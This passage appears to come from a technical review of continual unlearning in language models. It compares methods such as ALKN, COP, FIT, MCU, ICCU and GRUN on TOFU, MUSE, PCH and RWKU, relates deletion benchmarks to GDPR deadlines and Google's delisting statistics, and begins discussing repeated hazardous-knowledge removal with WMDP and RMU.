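Three additions adapt this to a sequence of requests. The first deals with data that earlier requests have already weakened. In ordinary training the gradient for a token grows with $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability, so the less the model remembers, the harder the training pushes. ALKN multiplies the loss for each token by a soft label,

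$$\tilde{y} = \sigma\big(s(\pi_{t-1} - 1)\big)$$

where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the token's probability before the request and $s$ is a constant. Take $s = 5$ as an illustration. A token with probability 0.95 gets a label of 0.44, and one that has already fallen to 0.1 gets a label of 0.011. Without the labels, the second token would push about ten times as hard as the first. With them, it pushes about a quarter as hard.

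The second addition is a mask that lets each request change only some of the weights. ALKN learns the mask during training from gradients on the forget and retain sets, and steers it away from weights that earlier requests changed. The third addition is a lower learning rate for any previously changed weights that the mask still allows to change.

Phi-1.5 had to forget four TOFU authors per request, and its utility fell from 0.524 to 0.453 over five requests. Wuerkaixi and colleagues report a loss of less than 0.06, which matches these figures only if measured from the model after the first request. The table shows the results when they removed one addition at a time.

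| Version of ALKN | Utility after five requests | Word overlap on the fifth forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.453 | 0.331 |
| Without soft labels | 0.335 | 0.234 |
| Without the mask | 0.389 | 0.307 |
| Without lower learning rates | 0.377 | 0.252 |

Every addition improves utility, and the soft labels improve it most. But the weakened versions also forget more, and Wuerkaixi and colleagues treat an overlap of about 0.35 as sufficient forgetting. Part of this gain therefore comes from preventing ALKN from forgetting more than necessary, which is the purpose of the soft labels.

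Successive requests are harder to handle with longer texts. When the requests were to delete three Harry Potter books, one at a time, ALKN's word overlap on retained text fell from 0.694 to 0.459. The overlap for NPO with either retain-set term fell to zero.

ALKN has to store one bit per weight to mark the weights that earlier requests changed. For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes less than a gigabyte and does not grow with more requests. However, the supply of unmarked weights runs out. Once most weights are marked, ALKN can no longer direct a new request to unmarked ones, and its low learning rate applies nearly everywhere. Five requests are too few to show when this would happen. ALKN also needs a retain set throughout.

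### COP: updates that earlier data cannot feel

Changing different weights does not guarantee different effects, because every input passes through the whole network. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* makes this objection to ALKN and proposes Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), which constrains the effects directly. Let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the forgetting loss for an earlier request $i$, and $\theta_i$ the weights when that request was finished. During request $k$, COP aims to keep

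$$\left|\mathcal{L}_i(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i)\right| \le \epsilon_i \qquad \text{for every } i < k$$

The limit applies in both directions. A rise in the loss means deleted facts are coming back, and a fall means the model is forgetting more than the earlier request required, which usually lowers its utility.

The old forget sets are gone by then, so nobody can compute $\mathcal{L}_i$. COP replaces the limit with a condition on each small weight change $\Delta\theta$. To first order, the change leaves $\mathcal{L}_i$ where it was if it is perpendicular to the gradient $g_i$ of that loss:

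$$\langle g_i, \Delta\theta \rangle = 0$$

This is the interference condition. Storing $g_i$ for every request would take as much memory as another copy of the trainable weights each time, but the gradient has a useful structure. In a linear layer, the gradient for one example is a product $\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is the input that reaches the layer and $\delta$ measures how the loss responds to the layer's output. If the change to the layer's weights satisfies

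$$\Delta W\,x = 0$$

for every input $x$ that the old forget set produced, then the interference condition holds whatever $\delta$ was. The layer simply responds to the old data as it did before.

COP enforces this by projection. After each request it records the main directions of the layer's inputs on the forget set, as the columns of a matrix $V$. For the next request it replaces the gradient $G$ with

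$$\tilde{G} = G\,(I - VV^\top)$$

Suppose a layer has two inputs and the old forget set used only the first, so that $x = (1, 0)$. If a row of the new gradient is $(3, 4)$, the projection turns it into $(0, 4)$. The layer still learns from the second input, but its output on the old data does not change. COP also projects the gradient of the retain-set loss, so that training on retained text cannot restore what an earlier request removed.

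The paper proves that outputs on a protected example stay exactly the same through any number of later requests if every trainable weight belongs to a projected linear layer, the projection applies to the final update, and all the example's inputs lie within the recorded directions. The experiments do not fully meet any of these conditions. The embeddings are not projected, the AdamW optimiser rescales the update after the projection, and COP records at most 256 directions per request in each layer. Paraphrases of the deleted text may also lie outside those directions.

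The recorded directions take little memory, but later requests can no longer use them. In a layer with 3,072 inputs, twelve requests that each record the maximum of 256 directions would use up the entire space, and a thirteenth could not change the layer. Recording fewer directions per request postpones this but weakens the protection. The published tests stop at five requests.

### O3, ALKN and COP on the same requests

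The COP paper also compares the three methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using two streams of five requests. One stream removes ten TOFU authors, two per request, and the other removes 20 real people from RWKU, four per request. The table gives the scores after the fifth request, with forgetting measured over all five. Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly given the true preceding tokens.

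| Method | TOFU: word overlap | Exact memorisation | Utility | RWKU: word overlap | Exact memorisation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.667 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.497 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.456 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.603 |
| NPO with COP | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.571 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.605 |
| SimNPO | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.554 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.620 |
| SimNPO with COP | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.600 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.720 |
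| "I don't know" training | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.056 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.559 |
| "I don't know" training with COP | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.477 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.569 |
| O3 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.639 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.062 |
| ALKN | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.040 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.156 |

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* concludes that neither O3 nor ALKN achieves forgetting while preserving utility. On TOFU, O3 has the best utility of any method but still predicts 91% of the deleted tokens, probably because its detector misses many of the queries. On RWKU, O3 forgets but loses nearly all its utility, presumably because the detector reacts to questions about people it should leave alone. ALKN collapses on TOFU. On RWKU, it has low utility and still retains much of what it should have forgotten.

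The claim is fair for these runs but less secure in general. O3's word overlap on TOFU is 0.34, almost the same as the 0.33 for NPO with COP. They differ on measures that give the model part of the true answer. Refusal training does badly on such measures even without a detector. The "I don't know" row, for example, has an overlap of 0.03 but exact memorisation of 0.55. A model can learn to begin with a refusal and still complete the answer once someone has started it. This is a weakness in O3, but it may come from the refusals as much as from the detector.

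ALKN's collapse is harder to explain. When its developers tested it on Phi-1.5, it kept 87% of its utility over five larger TOFU requests, and its utility stayed well above zero through the 300 requests of PCH. The collapse occurred with a different model and with different people tuning the method. ALKN may therefore need careful adjustment for each new model, which would be a drawback.

COP's own gains are clearest on TOFU, where NPO loses 0.20 of utility between the first and fifth requests and NPO with COP loses 0.04. But after the first request, when COP has nothing to protect and should make no difference, utility is already 0.658 for NPO and 0.614 for NPO with COP. The separate tuning of the two versions must account for that gap, so it may affect the later figures too. Most of the RWKU utilities exceed the score before unlearning, but they are inflated because the utility score partly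 uses the same questions that the methods trained on as a retain set. All the results come from a single random seed.

### FIT: filtering and routing

Another way to limit the damage is to do less unlearning. For each request, FIT, introduced in *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), determines which text to unlearn, how aggressively, and in which layers.

FIT's filter splits a new request into chunks and compares each with the text of all earlier requests. It keeps any chunk that resembles none of them. A similar chunk gets a second test, because "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" are nearly identical sentences about different people. FIT computes the model's loss on the request with and without the chunk, and drops the chunk only if the two losses barely differ. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check that sensitive words remained after filtering. The loss test may still drop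 private text. If the loss is averaged over the request, removing a chunk that the model has memorized exactly as well as the rest leaves the loss unchanged, so the filter drops it however private it is.

The routing step measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the request's input embeddings, the vectors that represent its words. A weak response means that the model depends little on this text, so FIT uses an aggressive method such as training on random labels. It uses NPO for a medium response and NPO with a KL term for a strong one. The last step switches off each layer in turn and updates only the quarter of the layers whose removal changes the loss most, or eight layers in a 32-layer model.

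Xu and colleagues removed each part in turn and reran the PCH sequence on Llama-3-8B. The table gives Retain Utility, where 1 means a perfect match with the retrained model, and the final score on the GSM8K math problems.

| Version of FIT | 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 57.0 |
| Without routing | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 14.1 |
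| Without the filter | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 55.7 |
| Without layer selection | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 55.0 |

Only the routing clearly prevents accumulated degradation. Without it, utility is still close to the full method's after 60 requests but then drops, so a test that stopped at 60 would have ranked routing as the least important part. Removing the filter or the layer selection lowers utility early on, but the gap doesn't widen much afterwards. The final MMLU score without routing is 62.4, only three points below the full method's, so MMLU again reflects little of the lost utility.

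FIT's filter compares new requests with the earlier forget sets, so the company has to keep those sets, or at least their embeddings. People who asked for deletion may object to the company keeping a copy to process other people's requests. The filter also depends on earlier deletions having lasted. If the model has since recovered the earlier text, FIT will skip the matching chunk in the new request and leave that knowledge in place.

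### MCU: training each request from the original model

In sequential unlearning, each request starts from a model already damaged by the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues avoid this in MCU, a method for models that read images, by training a separate adapter on the original model for each request. They use gradient ascent on the forget set and gradient descent on a retain set. They store each adapter, and when a new request arrives, they merge all the adapters so far into one and add it to the original weights.

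When adapters from different requests are added together, they can cancel where they push a weight in opposite directions and strengthen the unlearning where they push in the same direction. MCU merges them without further training. It first keeps only the strongest directions of each adapter and scales down the few coordinates that would otherwise dominate the sum. It then adjusts the directions just enough that those from different requests do not oppose each other, and adds them up.

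The table shows accuracy on image questions after 50 requests in ICU-Bench, for Qwen2-VL-7B. The unlearning loss is the same in every row.

| Procedure | People to forget | Retained people |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.0 | 88.6 |
| Sequential training | 15.2 | 47.8 |
| Separate adapters, plain addition | 47.9 | 80.7 |
| Separate adapters, strongest directions only, with scaling | 36.0 | 84.2 |
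| MCU | 31.4 | 85.4 |

Training separately for each request and adding the results preserves most of the knowledge about retained people, even before the merging steps. It also forgets much less than training on the requests in sequence, so the two methods' retention scores are not directly comparable. The merging steps then improve both forgetting and retention, so less forgetting cannot explain that gain.

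Wang and colleagues also left one adapter out of the merge and tested the model on the seven people that adapter covered. The model had still partly forgotten them. Requests therefore affect each other even when they are not applied one after another, at least where the deleted records are as similar as ICU-Bench's medical reports and labour contracts. This also makes a deletion hard to reverse, since removing its adapter does not fully restore the forgotten information.

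MCU's result should not depend on the order of requests, because every adapter starts from the same model and adding the adapters in a different order gives the same sum.

However, the company has to keep both the adapters and the original model, which still contains all the deleted data, because the next merge starts from them. An adapter with 20 million parameters, the size that O3 uses, takes about 40 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. A hundred requests would need 4 gigabytes, and ten thousand would need 400. Merging also compares each adapter's directions with those of every other adapter, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the number of requests.

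### ICCU and GRUN: leaving the weights alone

*ICCU* does no training. For each request, it clusters the forget-set examples by meaning and asks a language model to write a one-sentence refusal rule describing each cluster's topic. It stores each rule with its cluster's centre and discards the examples. ICCU then measures each incoming query's average distance from the nearest centres. If the query is far away, the model answers normally. Otherwise, a language model reads the few nearest rules and decides whether the query falls under one of them, because a harmless question can land near a sensitive cluster.

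A separate filter can decide first, which adds a model call for each query that reaches the rules. Alternatively, the rules can go into the model's instructions, and one call produces both the decision and a draft answer. If a rule matched, the system replaces the draft with a refusal.

The rules form a set, so their order of arrival makes no difference, and a company can undo a deletion by removing the corresponding rules. After the three TOFU splits arrived in sequence, the filter refused at least 92.5% of questions about the forgotten authors. The models tested had never learned about those authors, so the result measures how well the filter recognises a topic, not whether a model has lost knowledge.

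ICCU cannot damage the weights, but its utility can still fall as rules accumulate and wrongly block more ordinary questions. With rules about hazardous knowledge in three subjects, it refused about 3% of ordinary MMLU questions. If each new request wrongly blocked one unrelated question in a thousand, independently of the others, the system would refuse about 10% of ordinary questions after 100 requests and about 63% after 1,000. The real rate depends on how closely the deleted topics resemble everyday ones. The rules are also a readable list of what people wanted forgotten, which helps auditors but would also help anyone who stole it.

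GRUN sits between a filter and an adapter. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, leave the weights frozen and adjust the model's internal representation $h$ of the last token of a query, at three of its later layers. With $M$ requests, the representation becomes

$$h' = h + c\sum_{j=1}^{M} g_j(h)\,\phi_j(h)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is a small trained transformation that pushes the representation towards a refusal or some other unlearned response. The gate $g_j$ is a number between 0 and 1, trained to be near 1 for the data of request $j$ and near 0 for retained data. GRUN trains a gate and transformation separately for each request, so its result does not depend on the order of requests either.

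The coefficient $c$ shrinks as the number of requests grows, which stops many half-open gates from adding up to a large disturbance. The smaller coefficient also weakens every earlier deletion. If $c$ were $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of requests, a query about one deleted person would receive the full adjustment after one request but only a tenth of it after ten. A test of GRUN should therefore recheck the first request as later ones arrive. Each module is smaller than 0.05% of the model, but a thousand of them could approach half its size, and every gate has to run on every query.

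O3, ICCU and GRUN leave the data in the weights, but this is a weaker objection than it seems, because Ren and colleagues found evidence that gradient ascent and NPO do not remove it either. They fine-tuned models on some TOFU authors, unlearned part of that data with one of these two methods, and compared the models' internal representations. If the data had been removed, questions about the deleted authors should have had representations similar to those of questions about authors the model had never seen. Instead they formed a separate group, far from both the retained and the unseen authors. Adding a question about a deleted author to an ordinary one, such as a question about the Eiffel Tower, also made the model answer the ordinary question worse. The unlearned models had apparently learned to recognise the deleted topic and suppress their answers.

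If that holds generally, gradient-based unlearning is also a kind of filter, built into the weights and harder to inspect. But a user who downloads a model with O3 or ICCU can switch the filter off in seconds, while undoing gradient ascent takes some further training. This difference matters a great deal if anybody can download the model, but little if it stays on a company's servers.

### What a fair test should report

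The costs differ so much between methods that a single pair of forgetting and utility curves cannot rank them.

| Method | What grows or runs out | What the company keeps | Does order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | detectors to run on every query | data derived from each deleted example, the original weights | yes |
| ALKN | weights that no request has used | a record of changed weights | yes |
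| COP | directions open to new updates | the main directions of old forget-set inputs | yes |
| FIT | old text to compare with | earlier forget sets or their embeddings | yes |
| MCU | adapters to store and merge | all the adapters, the original weights | no |
| ICCU | rules and wrongful refusals | rules, cluster centres, the original weights | no |
| GRUN | gates to run on every query | all the gates and transformations, the original weights | no |

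An evaluation should score forgetting separately for each past request and repeat those scores after every later request. An average over all deletions would hide the slow weakening of forgetting that GRUN's coefficient could cause. The evaluation should also compare methods at equal levels of forgetting, since ALKN without its soft labels forgets more but retains less. It should include a measure that gives the model part of the answer, since O3 looks acceptable on TOFU until it is tested this way.

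Tests of any method with a detector, gate or filter should count missed queries and false alarms separately and plot both against the number of requests. The questions should include paraphrases and near neighbours, such as retained people with similar records. Scoring the model again with the detector switched off would show what remains in the weights. Methods that change the weights need to be checked for what further training or compression brings back. Xu and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-3-8B. FIT's forgetting held up best after fine-tuning on a mixture of retained and unrelated data and after compression to four-bit weights, while O3's and ALKN's held up moderately.

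Results should include storage and computing time per query at 10, 100 and 1,000 requests, along with a list of everything derived from the deleted data that the company must keep. COP and ALKN should be tested on sequences long enough to exhaust their free directions or weights, which five requests will not do. The four methods that depend on request order should be tested with several orders and several seeds, and each competitor should be tuned with the same effort. Without equal tuning, the disagreement over whether ALKN collapses will recur with the next method.

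## How closely the tests match privacy and copyright requests

Papers on successive deletion often cite the law to justify their experiments. Zare Zade and colleagues, who remove TOFU's fictitious authors in several steps, write that their setting "mirrors rolling Right-to-be-Forgotten requests in practice". Lee and colleagues justify their MUSE experiments with an example in which two people ask for deletion 31 days apart under a 30-day limit. Both claims can be checked against the text of the law and the requests that search engines already receive.

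### How long a company can wait

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the deletion of their personal data in certain cases. According to Ren and colleagues, these include cases where the company no longer needs the data, where it processed the data unlawfully, and where the person has withdrawn consent. Article 12, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, requires the company to tell the person what it has done "without undue delay" and within one month of receiving the request. The company can take two further months where necessary, given the complexity and number of the requests. It must announce any extension within the first month and explain the delay, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long will it take?*.

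MUSE's 30 days is therefore close to the ordinary limit, but it leaves out the extension. Suppose Alice's request arrives on January 1 and Bob's on February 1, 31 days later. Alice's request is due on February 1, so the company has to finish her deletion before it can start on Bob's. With an extension, her deadline moves to April 1, while Bob's ordinary deadline is March 1. A single unlearning run in late February would then cover both requests. The company would still need a good reason to delay Alice's deletion, and a steady flow of requests it could have planned for may not be one.

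Requests that arrive closer together can share a run without any extension. If a company starts a round every $P$ days, and each round takes $R$ days to run and check, someone who asks just after a round has started waits $P + R$ days. To meet a limit of $L$ days for everyone, the company needs

$$P + R \le L$$

If requests must be met within 30 days and each round takes a week, rounds can start at most 23 days apart, which means about 16 rounds a year. If the company could extend the deadline for every request to about 90 days, rounds could start 83 days apart, and four or five a year would be enough. A monthly cycle misses the ordinary deadline for people who ask just after the cut-off, unless the run takes almost no time. Faster unlearning methods therefore allow fewer rounds, because they leave more of the 30 days for collecting requests.

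In Britain, the 2025 provisions in *Data protection and privacy* replace the one-month wording with an "applicable time period" that a separate article defines. California's Delete Act covers data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. Since August 2026 it has required them to collect deletion requests from a state platform at least every 45 days. The law is about brokers' databases, but it makes handling deletion requests in batches normal practice.

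### Whether erasure has to reach the weights

A deadline doesn't settle what a company has to delete. The company can remove a record from its training data and leave the model unchanged. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to judge each case. If a company developed a model unlawfully, regulators may order it to delete data or, in some cases, the model itself. Privacy law therefore has some reach into models, but this falls far short of a duty to run an unlearning method every month.

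Ren and colleagues describe a service in which people who suspect that a model was trained on their data file a request, and the developer unlearns the data and releases an updated model. OpenAI's portal is the clearest public example of a company handling such requests, but OpenAI suppresses output instead of unlearning the data. Such a filter avoids the damage that MUSE and PCH measure, though wrongful refusals could still accumulate. Ren and colleagues think that filtering would not be enough if privacy law demands strong guarantees of removal, as it may. The benchmarks are best read as tests of what would happen if regulators required developers to change the weights.

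### Deletion requests at Google

Search engines have the longest public record of erasure requests. In May 2014, the EU's highest court ruled that people could ask search engines to remove certain results from searches for their name. By mid-February 2025, Google had counted 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 web addresses in its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*.

Google received more than 27,000 requests in the first week, after which the rate fell and steadied. Subtracting its running weekly totals gives between about 119,000 and 179,000 requests in every year from 2015 to 2024. In 2024 it received about 177,000, or about 490 a day, and the average request listed 4.6 addresses.

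These people asked for less than unlearning. Google removes a page only from results for the person's name, so the page stays online and other searches can still find it. Removing one page also does not harm the rest of the index. The figures are a guide to how many Europeans use an erasure right when it is easy to use, but an AI company may receive far fewer requests.

Private individuals have filed 90.7% of the requests since 2016, but about 1% of requesters account for a fifth of the addresses, or 1.4 million. Google dates this figure to January 2018, although 1.4 million is a fifth of the 2025 total. In an older breakdown reported by Search Engine Land, the 1,000 most frequent filers, mostly law firms and reputation agencies, made 14.6% of requests.

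Some people also make more than one request. Despite its title, *Insights about the first three years of the right to be forgotten* covers five years, in which about 502,000 requesters contacted Google. By the end of that period, Google had received about 809,000 requests in total, an average of 1.6 per requester. The most frequent requesters raise that average, so most people may have asked only once.

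Repeat requests matter because each request in the benchmarks usually concerns different people. A second request from the same person would cover facts that the model has already partly forgotten, and Wuerkaixi and colleagues found that fixed-length training does extra damage in that situation. Frequent filers are another risk, and Xu and colleagues, who built PCH, consider an attacker who sends a flood of deletion requests to make the model collapse. Reputation agencies' share of the requests to Google shows how easily a few parties can fill a queue, though nothing suggests that the agencies want to harm Google.

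Not every request leads to a deletion. As *Five years of the right to be forgotten* explains, Google has to decide whether a person's privacy outweighs the public's right to lawful information. It refused to delist 48.7% of the addresses it had reviewed. For example, it kept 11 addresses about a politician because of his or her current public role. An AI company would presumably have to make similar decisions before it had a forget set.

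### Rounds in a year

*ICCU* assumes that each processing round will mix several topics, because updating the model for every request is impractical. The table applies this batching to two intervals, using Google's 2024 request volume as a high estimate.

| | Monthly rounds | Rounds every 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds per year | 12 | about 8 |
| Requests per round | about 14,750 | about 21,900 |
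| Time covered by MUSE's 4 requests | 4 months | 6 months |
| Time covered by PCH's 300 requests | 25 years | 37 years |

With batching, the number of rounds depends on the schedule and barely on how many people ask. A model in service for two years would go through 24 monthly rounds, or 16 at the slower pace. MUSE's sequence is too short to cover that, and PCH's, at 300 requests, is far too long. If a company handled each request separately, 300 requests would arrive in about 15 hours at Google's rate, and more than 350,000 would arrive in two years.

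A more popular AI company would have more requests to handle in each round. If a company received only a hundredth of Google's requests, a monthly round would still involve about 150 people. Even if it refused half of them, it would have to remove about 75 people at once, more than the 30 at which gradient ascent began to collapse on RWKU. RWKU is also the benchmark closest to the form a request might take, since a person writing to an AI company may supply little more than a name.

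The mismatch looks smaller than it is when measured in tokens. At the 2024 rate of requests and its overall approval rate, Google would delist about 34,800 web addresses a month. If each page contained 50 tokens about the person concerned, that would be 1.7 million tokens, which is within the range of MUSE's scalability test. But those tokens would be scattered facts about thousands of unrelated people, so the coreset effect seen on MUSE's news articles would probably help little.

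A sequence of unlearning rounds ends when a company replaces the model with one trained on data from which the deleted material has already been removed, because no earlier unlearning carries over. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recommends regular updates of this kind. The number of rounds a model must undergo therefore depends partly on how often the company replaces it.

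### Removing ten books one at a time

Copyright removal involves fewer parties and longer texts. Dou and colleagues suggest that a court that found a developer liable might order it to remove a work from its model, and might accept a remedy cheaper than full retraining. To test such removals, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for one epoch on ten books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright works, then tried to remove the books one after another. Llama had to forget all ten, starting with *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* and reaching *Pride and Prejudice* at the fifth step. Mistral had to forget the first six.

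Their method, Stable Sequential Unlearning (SSU), trains a copy of the current model on the book and then subtracts the change, as ALKN does. SSU also trains the copy on passages paired with the wrong continuations and updates only the weights that respond most strongly to the book. It needs no retain set. The table gives Llama's scores on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10.

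| Method | MMLU after 1 book | 5 books | 10 books | MT-Bench after 1 book | 5 books | 10 books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 58.2 | 31.0 | 20.0 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Gradient ascent with retained books | 65.4 | 64.0 | 60.8 | 8.0 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Plain subtraction | 66.2 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| NPO | 66.0 | 62.0 | 54.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
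| SSU | 66.3 | 64.3 | 60.2 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 8.0 |

After one book, every method except gradient ascent looks harmless. By the tenth, plain subtraction has destroyed the model, and gradient ascent with retained books keeps most of its MMLU score but loses nearly half its conversational ability. SSU does best overall, though it also loses six points of MMLU. Dou and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth after the fifth book, which should have made the later steps gentler, but NPO still lost seven more points.

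The experiment is much weaker evidence about forgetting. The researchers gave the model 100 tokens of a book and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the next 100. Before unlearning, Llama scored 0.153 out of 1 on the first book and 0.138 on passages from 100 other Gutenberg books that it was supposed to retain. It had evidently memorized little of the text in one epoch of fine-tuning, so the methods differed by only hundredths of a point. After SSU, the score on the first book was 0.143.

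Dou and colleagues scored each removed book again after later steps and found that, with every method they tested, some scores rose. For instance, NPO's score on the first book rose at the ninth step. They suggest that training on later, unrelated books brings earlier ones back. That is plausible, and owners of removed books would have most reason to fear this failure. But the whole effect of unlearning is about 0.01, so a rise of similar size could easily be noise. The same experiment would be far more convincing on books that a model can recite at length.

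There is also no run that unlearns all ten books at once to compare with the sequence. Copyright owners may well request the removal of far more text than the benchmarks test. If the Anthropic settlement had required unlearning, its 482,000 works, at 100,000 tokens each, would have made a forget set of about 48 billion tokens, nearly 15,000 times the largest in MUSE.

### The tests beside the real figures

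| | Requests | Size of each request | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU splits used as a sequence | 3 | 2, 10 and 20 invented authors | none |
| MUSE | 4 | 0.8 million tokens of news | 31 days in the example, none in the test |
| PCH | 300 | one short text | none |
| Dou and colleagues | 10 | one book | none |
| Google delisting, 2024 | about 177,000 | 4.6 web addresses on average | about 490 requests a day |
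| California's data brokers | whatever has arrived since the last collection | one person's data | at most 45 days between collections |
| Anthropic settlement | 1 | about 482,000 works | once |

PCH's requests are the right size for privacy, but it handles them one at a time. MUSE's rounds have a realistic length in tokens, but they contain similar text. TOFU's growing splits match neither privacy nor copyright requests. Google's yearly volume of requests has varied by about half since 2015, and nothing in the law would make a third round ten times as large as the first, as it is in TOFU.

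Zare Zade and colleagues also attribute part of the growing difficulty to the retain set, which shrinks with every TOFU request. That effect is an artifact of the benchmark, because a real developer would never run short of text to retain. Removing 1.7 million tokens a month from a training set of a trillion would take away about 0.002% in a year. The developer's difficulty would be choosing which small sample of the remaining text to train on while removing thousands of people's data.

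## Whether single-run tests of hazardous-knowledge removal miss accumulated damage

Researchers have also proposed using unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, meaning knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Without any deletion request, the developer decides what counts as hazardous, collects texts about it, and tries to remove a whole subject rather than one person's records or one author's books. Researchers who test this usually unlearn once and score the result once. If developers later repeat the removal and each repetition does further damage, these tests make unlearning look safer than it would be in use.

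### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which was built with specialists at a cost of more than $200,000. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. (One version of the paper counts 4,157.) Publishing questions about actual weapons would be dangerous, so the specialists asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. They also held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public questions work as a proxy.

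A model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%, the same as guessing. To check general ability, evaluators use MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.

The unlearning method that goes with WMDP is representation misdirection (RMU). It works on a model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it reads a text. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at one chosen layer for a text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ the activations of the model before unlearning. RMU minimises

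$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left\| h_\theta(x) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left\| h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \right\|^2$$

where $u$ is a random direction, $c$ sets how far to push and $\alpha$ weighs the two terms. The forget term scrambles what the model computes on hazardous texts. The retain term holds its activations on ordinary text where they were. Li and colleagues changed only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory on large models.

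They built the forget set from biology papers and GitHub text on the subjects the questions cover, rather than from the questions themselves, because they wanted a method that removes a subject given only a sample of it. The retain set was Wikipedia text. To remove both biology and cybersecurity, they alternated updates between the two subjects, so the whole experiment is a single joint run. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

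The figures below come from CUT, a forerunner of RMU. CUT pushes the activations away from those of an expert and towards those of a novice, whereas RMU pushes them in a random direction.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B after CUT | Yi-34B | Yi-34B after CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
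| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

After unlearning, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions falls almost to chance, while its MMLU score drops by only 1.5 points. This is a much better trade-off than most methods achieve on TOFU or MUSE. The argument that this result is misleading is as follows.

1. Evaluations of hazardous-knowledge removal unlearn once and score once.
2. Developers will have to repeat the removal during a model's life.
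3. Repeated removal harms a model more than removing the same material in one run.
4. The usual scores after a single run would not reveal that harm.

### Evaluations that unlearn once

The WMDP paper tests removal in single runs, and so do later papers. Pal and colleagues, who found the coreset effect in 2025, ran dozens of removals on WMDP's biology texts, but each run used its own subset and none built on another.

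*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) tests repeated deletion, but not on hazardous knowledge. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and rotates its activations whenever a query resembles the forget set. The paper tests it on ten successive requests to delete TOFU's invented authors. It uses WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, only for a separate comparison with other methods' published scores.

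Xu and colleagues describe existing unlearning datasets, including WMDP, as designed mainly for single runs, and they built PCH to fill that gap. Two papers, the O3 paper (in an appendix) and *ICCU*, have removed WMDP subjects one after another. Based on these few papers, which are not a systematic survey, the premise that hazardous-knowledge removal is tested in single runs is a fair description of common practice but not of every evaluation.

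### Why a developer might repeat the removal

The list of hazards to remove will probably change. Li and colleagues removed two of their three subjects but not chemistry, so a developer who later decided that chemistry was worth removing would need a further removal. Their biology questions concentrate on agents that could cause a pandemic, so a developer concerned about other hazards would want a different list.

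Developers may also repeat removal to close gaps. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that it is hard to decide what to remove, because a model may be able to work out hazardous information from harmless facts. The paper considers removing all of high-school chemistry to prevent this, but judges that likely to be overbroad. A developer who closes gaps one at a time moves toward overbroad removal in small steps, each of which may look reasonable alone.

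Li and colleagues suggest that when customers fine-tune a model through a developer's service, the developer run unlearning on it before making it available. A model fine-tuned several times would then need several removals. Knowledge can also return after removal by methods that change the weights, as *ICCU* notes, which is another reason to repeat a removal.

All of this makes it likely that developers will remove hazardous knowledge more than once, though that is a forecast. It leaves open whether they will repeat the removal on a model that earlier removals have already altered.

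### Starting again from the original weights

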